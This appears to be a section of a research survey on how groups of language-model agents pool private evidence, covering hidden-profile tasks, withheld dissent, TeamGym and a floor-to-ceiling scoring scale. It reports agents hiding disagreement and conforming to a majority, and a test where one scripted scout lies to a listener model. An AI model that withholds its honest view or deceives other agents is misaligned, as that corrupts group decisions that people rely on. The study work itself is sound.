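A reader given the transcripts did worse than a reader without any notes. Agents stated a private fact in full in at most 2.4% of cases, as measured by text matching. This figure is probably too low because text matching misses paraphrases, but the transcript reader's low scores also suggest that agents shared little of their evidence. Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised the accuracy of Llama's transcript reader by about 31 points and made no detectable difference to Qwen's.

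Errors can persist even when every fact is disclosed. In a second set of tasks, Imel and colleagues gave a reader every fact, with labels showing which agents had stated it. When the misleading facts were the shared ones, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. The reader had apparently treated a fact with four names beside it as better supported, although the experimenters had given the same fact to all four agents.

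### When a correct minority can spread

A group also needs its dissenters to speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. Having done so, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. The third rate, γ, is the net rate at which agents that see open disagreement move to the right answer. A small correct minority grows if corrections outpace conversions:

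(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the minority grows only when agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

The model ranked real groups fairly well. On HiddenBench, discussion improved less on the first vote in groups whose rate of hidden disagreement was further above their own threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced the hiding and increased the improvement. On MuSiQue, the relation was unclear. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong first majority, because groups recovered when agents shared private clues, and the model doesn't represent the evidence.

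Mansuri and colleagues therefore used a hidden-profile task to measure how well groups pool evidence separately from how well they use it. A group's accuracy on the task is roughly the share of rounds in which it pools enough facts to settle the question, multiplied by the chance that it then answers correctly. Reasoning models were good at answering once they had enough facts but bad at pooling them, because they mostly shared facts that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, pooled more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. Agents had to use a fixed format and could share at most one private clue per turn, so freer conversations might give a different result.

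On other tasks, combining the facts is the harder part. *SILO-BENCH* (2026) reports that agents communicated actively but failed to turn what they exchanged into correct joint computations. Groups of more than 50 agents never succeeded on its hardest tasks.

### What the informed agent matches

The single model that holds all the facts has the same information as the whole group, but it uses less compute. In the nine-task study, four agents spoke in each of 15 rounds, making 60 messages before the final votes, while the informed agent answered once. This imbalance favours the group, so it makes the group's loss more convincing. If the group won, a fair comparison would need to give the informed agent as many samples as the group had calls.

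A single answer from an informed agent is also less accurate than the evidence allows. On the three evacuation tasks, GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts were right 43.3% of the time before discussion and 68.9% after it. Li and colleagues did not report whether a vote over more samples from informed agents would have done as well as discussion.

Tran and Kiela prove that no group can beat the informed agent, which holds all the evidence. They acknowledge that the proof assumes perfect use of that evidence and that real models can lose track of long documents, so a group could still beat the informed agent in practice.

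In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) handle long documents by extracting the few facts that a decision depends on. They built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers, software and other real material, and tested eight models under three conditions: one model received all the decisive facts, a team received them divided among its members, or the team members had to find them in source documents. Dividing the facts lowered success by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them lowered it by a further 19.9.

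The first gap reflects more than poor sharing, because the team also had a coordinator that chose who spoke and made the final decision, and messages had a token limit. Raising that limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6% on two sets of legal tasks where members worked from documents. The main comparison has no matching single-model condition for the second gap, so some of that gap may come from the difficulty of searching documents, which a single model would also face.

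Group members who hold no decisive facts can considerably lower the group's success rate. In one test on tax problems, Park and colleagues gave such members source documents to read, then had the final decision maker answer from everyone's messages. The decisive facts reached the decision maker in both versions of the test, but it succeeded 21.2% of the time with those members' messages included and 68.9% of the time when the researchers deleted them and changed nothing else.

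Training can improve how agents share evidence. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based only on the quality of the final decision. They tested it on financial questions for teams of four, which were larger than the teams in the financial training questions. Its score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. When the original model made the final decision after a discussion among trained agents, it did about as well as the trained model, so the improvement in the decisions they compared came from the discussion and not from a better final judgment.

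### A floor and a ceiling

Sometimes an experimenter cannot give one model all the evidence. Hospitals may be unable to pool patient records, competing firms may each own part of the evidence, or the material may not fit in one context window. In the first two cases, the experimenter can still build test tasks with invented records and test a model that has all of them. When the material is too long, the experimenter can give the model only the decisive facts, as in *TeamGym*, provided that the result is not presented as the score of a model that had to read everything.

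The vote without discussion is then the floor and the informed agent the ceiling. If V is the accuracy without discussion, D the accuracy after it and F the accuracy of the informed agent, the group's position is

(D − V) / (F − V)

A position of 0 means discussion added nothing, and 1 means the group did as well as one agent with all the facts. The table applies this scale to results from Li and colleagues, who score a group by the share of its members that choose the right option. The first three columns of figures are percentages.

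| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Informed individual | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, three evacuation tasks | 1.1 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 0.45 |
| People, same three tasks | 19.8 | 15.6 | 41.7 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HiddenBench | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 | 0.59 |

Much of the difference between GPT-4.1's 20% and Gemini's 67% comes from the tasks. GPT-4.1 agents did poorly on the evacuation problems even with all the facts, and discussion closed almost half of the gap between their accuracy before it and their accuracy with all the facts. The human groups' accuracy fell slightly after discussion, by an amount that could easily be chance.

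The position should be reported with the group's accuracy, the floor and the ceiling. If the floor is 75% and the ceiling 80%, an error of two points in the group's score moves its position by 0.4. The position can also exceed 1, because a group can score higher than one informed answer. The position of Mythos 5 is uncertain because Anthropic did not publish the result of a vote without discussion, which would set the floor. With a ceiling of 100%, the position would be 0.85 if the floor were zero and 0.81 if the floor were 20%.

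### Four sources, one of them lying

Anthropic's other test penalizes an agent for believing a claim that only one source makes, which hidden-profile tasks reward. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. The listener's instructions don't mention that a source might be unreliable.

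Anthropic compared the listener with two reference policies, a floor and a ceiling. The floor, "Trust everyone", averages all the reports. The ceiling, "Learn who lies", drops the liar's reports as soon as they have contradicted two other scouts. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 0.62. Newer models generally covered more of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

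The listener can detect lies because the scouts' coverage overlaps. Suppose one scout reports that traffic on a road is moving at 60 km/h and another reports 15. One of them is wrong, but the listener cannot tell which. If a third scout also reports 60, and only one scout lies, the second is the liar, and the listener can discount its later reports even on roads that nobody else has seen. Averaging the three reports gives 45, which would lead the listener to choose a slower alternative route at 50. The median gives 60 without identifying the liar, so it would be a useful third policy to test wherever three scouts cover the same road. Neither the median nor the average protects the listener on a road that only the liar covers.

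A decisive private fact in a hidden-profile task looks much like that last case, because one agent reports it and nobody else can confirm it. Suppose a listener accepts any lone report that goes against the consensus with probability t. The listener then decides correctly with probability t if the report is true and decisive, and with probability 1 − t if it is a lie. If greater suspicion lowers t from 0.8 to 0.3, the chance of deciding correctly rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the report is a lie, but falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when it is true. Anthropic makes the same point, that adjusting one overall level of trust fixes one failure by worsening the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so its advantage cannot come simply from being more trusting or more suspicious.

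With a better rule, a listener could reject a report that contradicts other witnesses and still act on one that adds something they could not have seen. The false traffic report contradicts two scouts who saw the same road. The news that a dam is about to release water contradicts nothing the other leaders know, even though it is a reason to avoid their preferred route. A careful liar would then lie only about what nobody else can see, so the listener would need either a record of the source's past accuracy or some way to check the claim.
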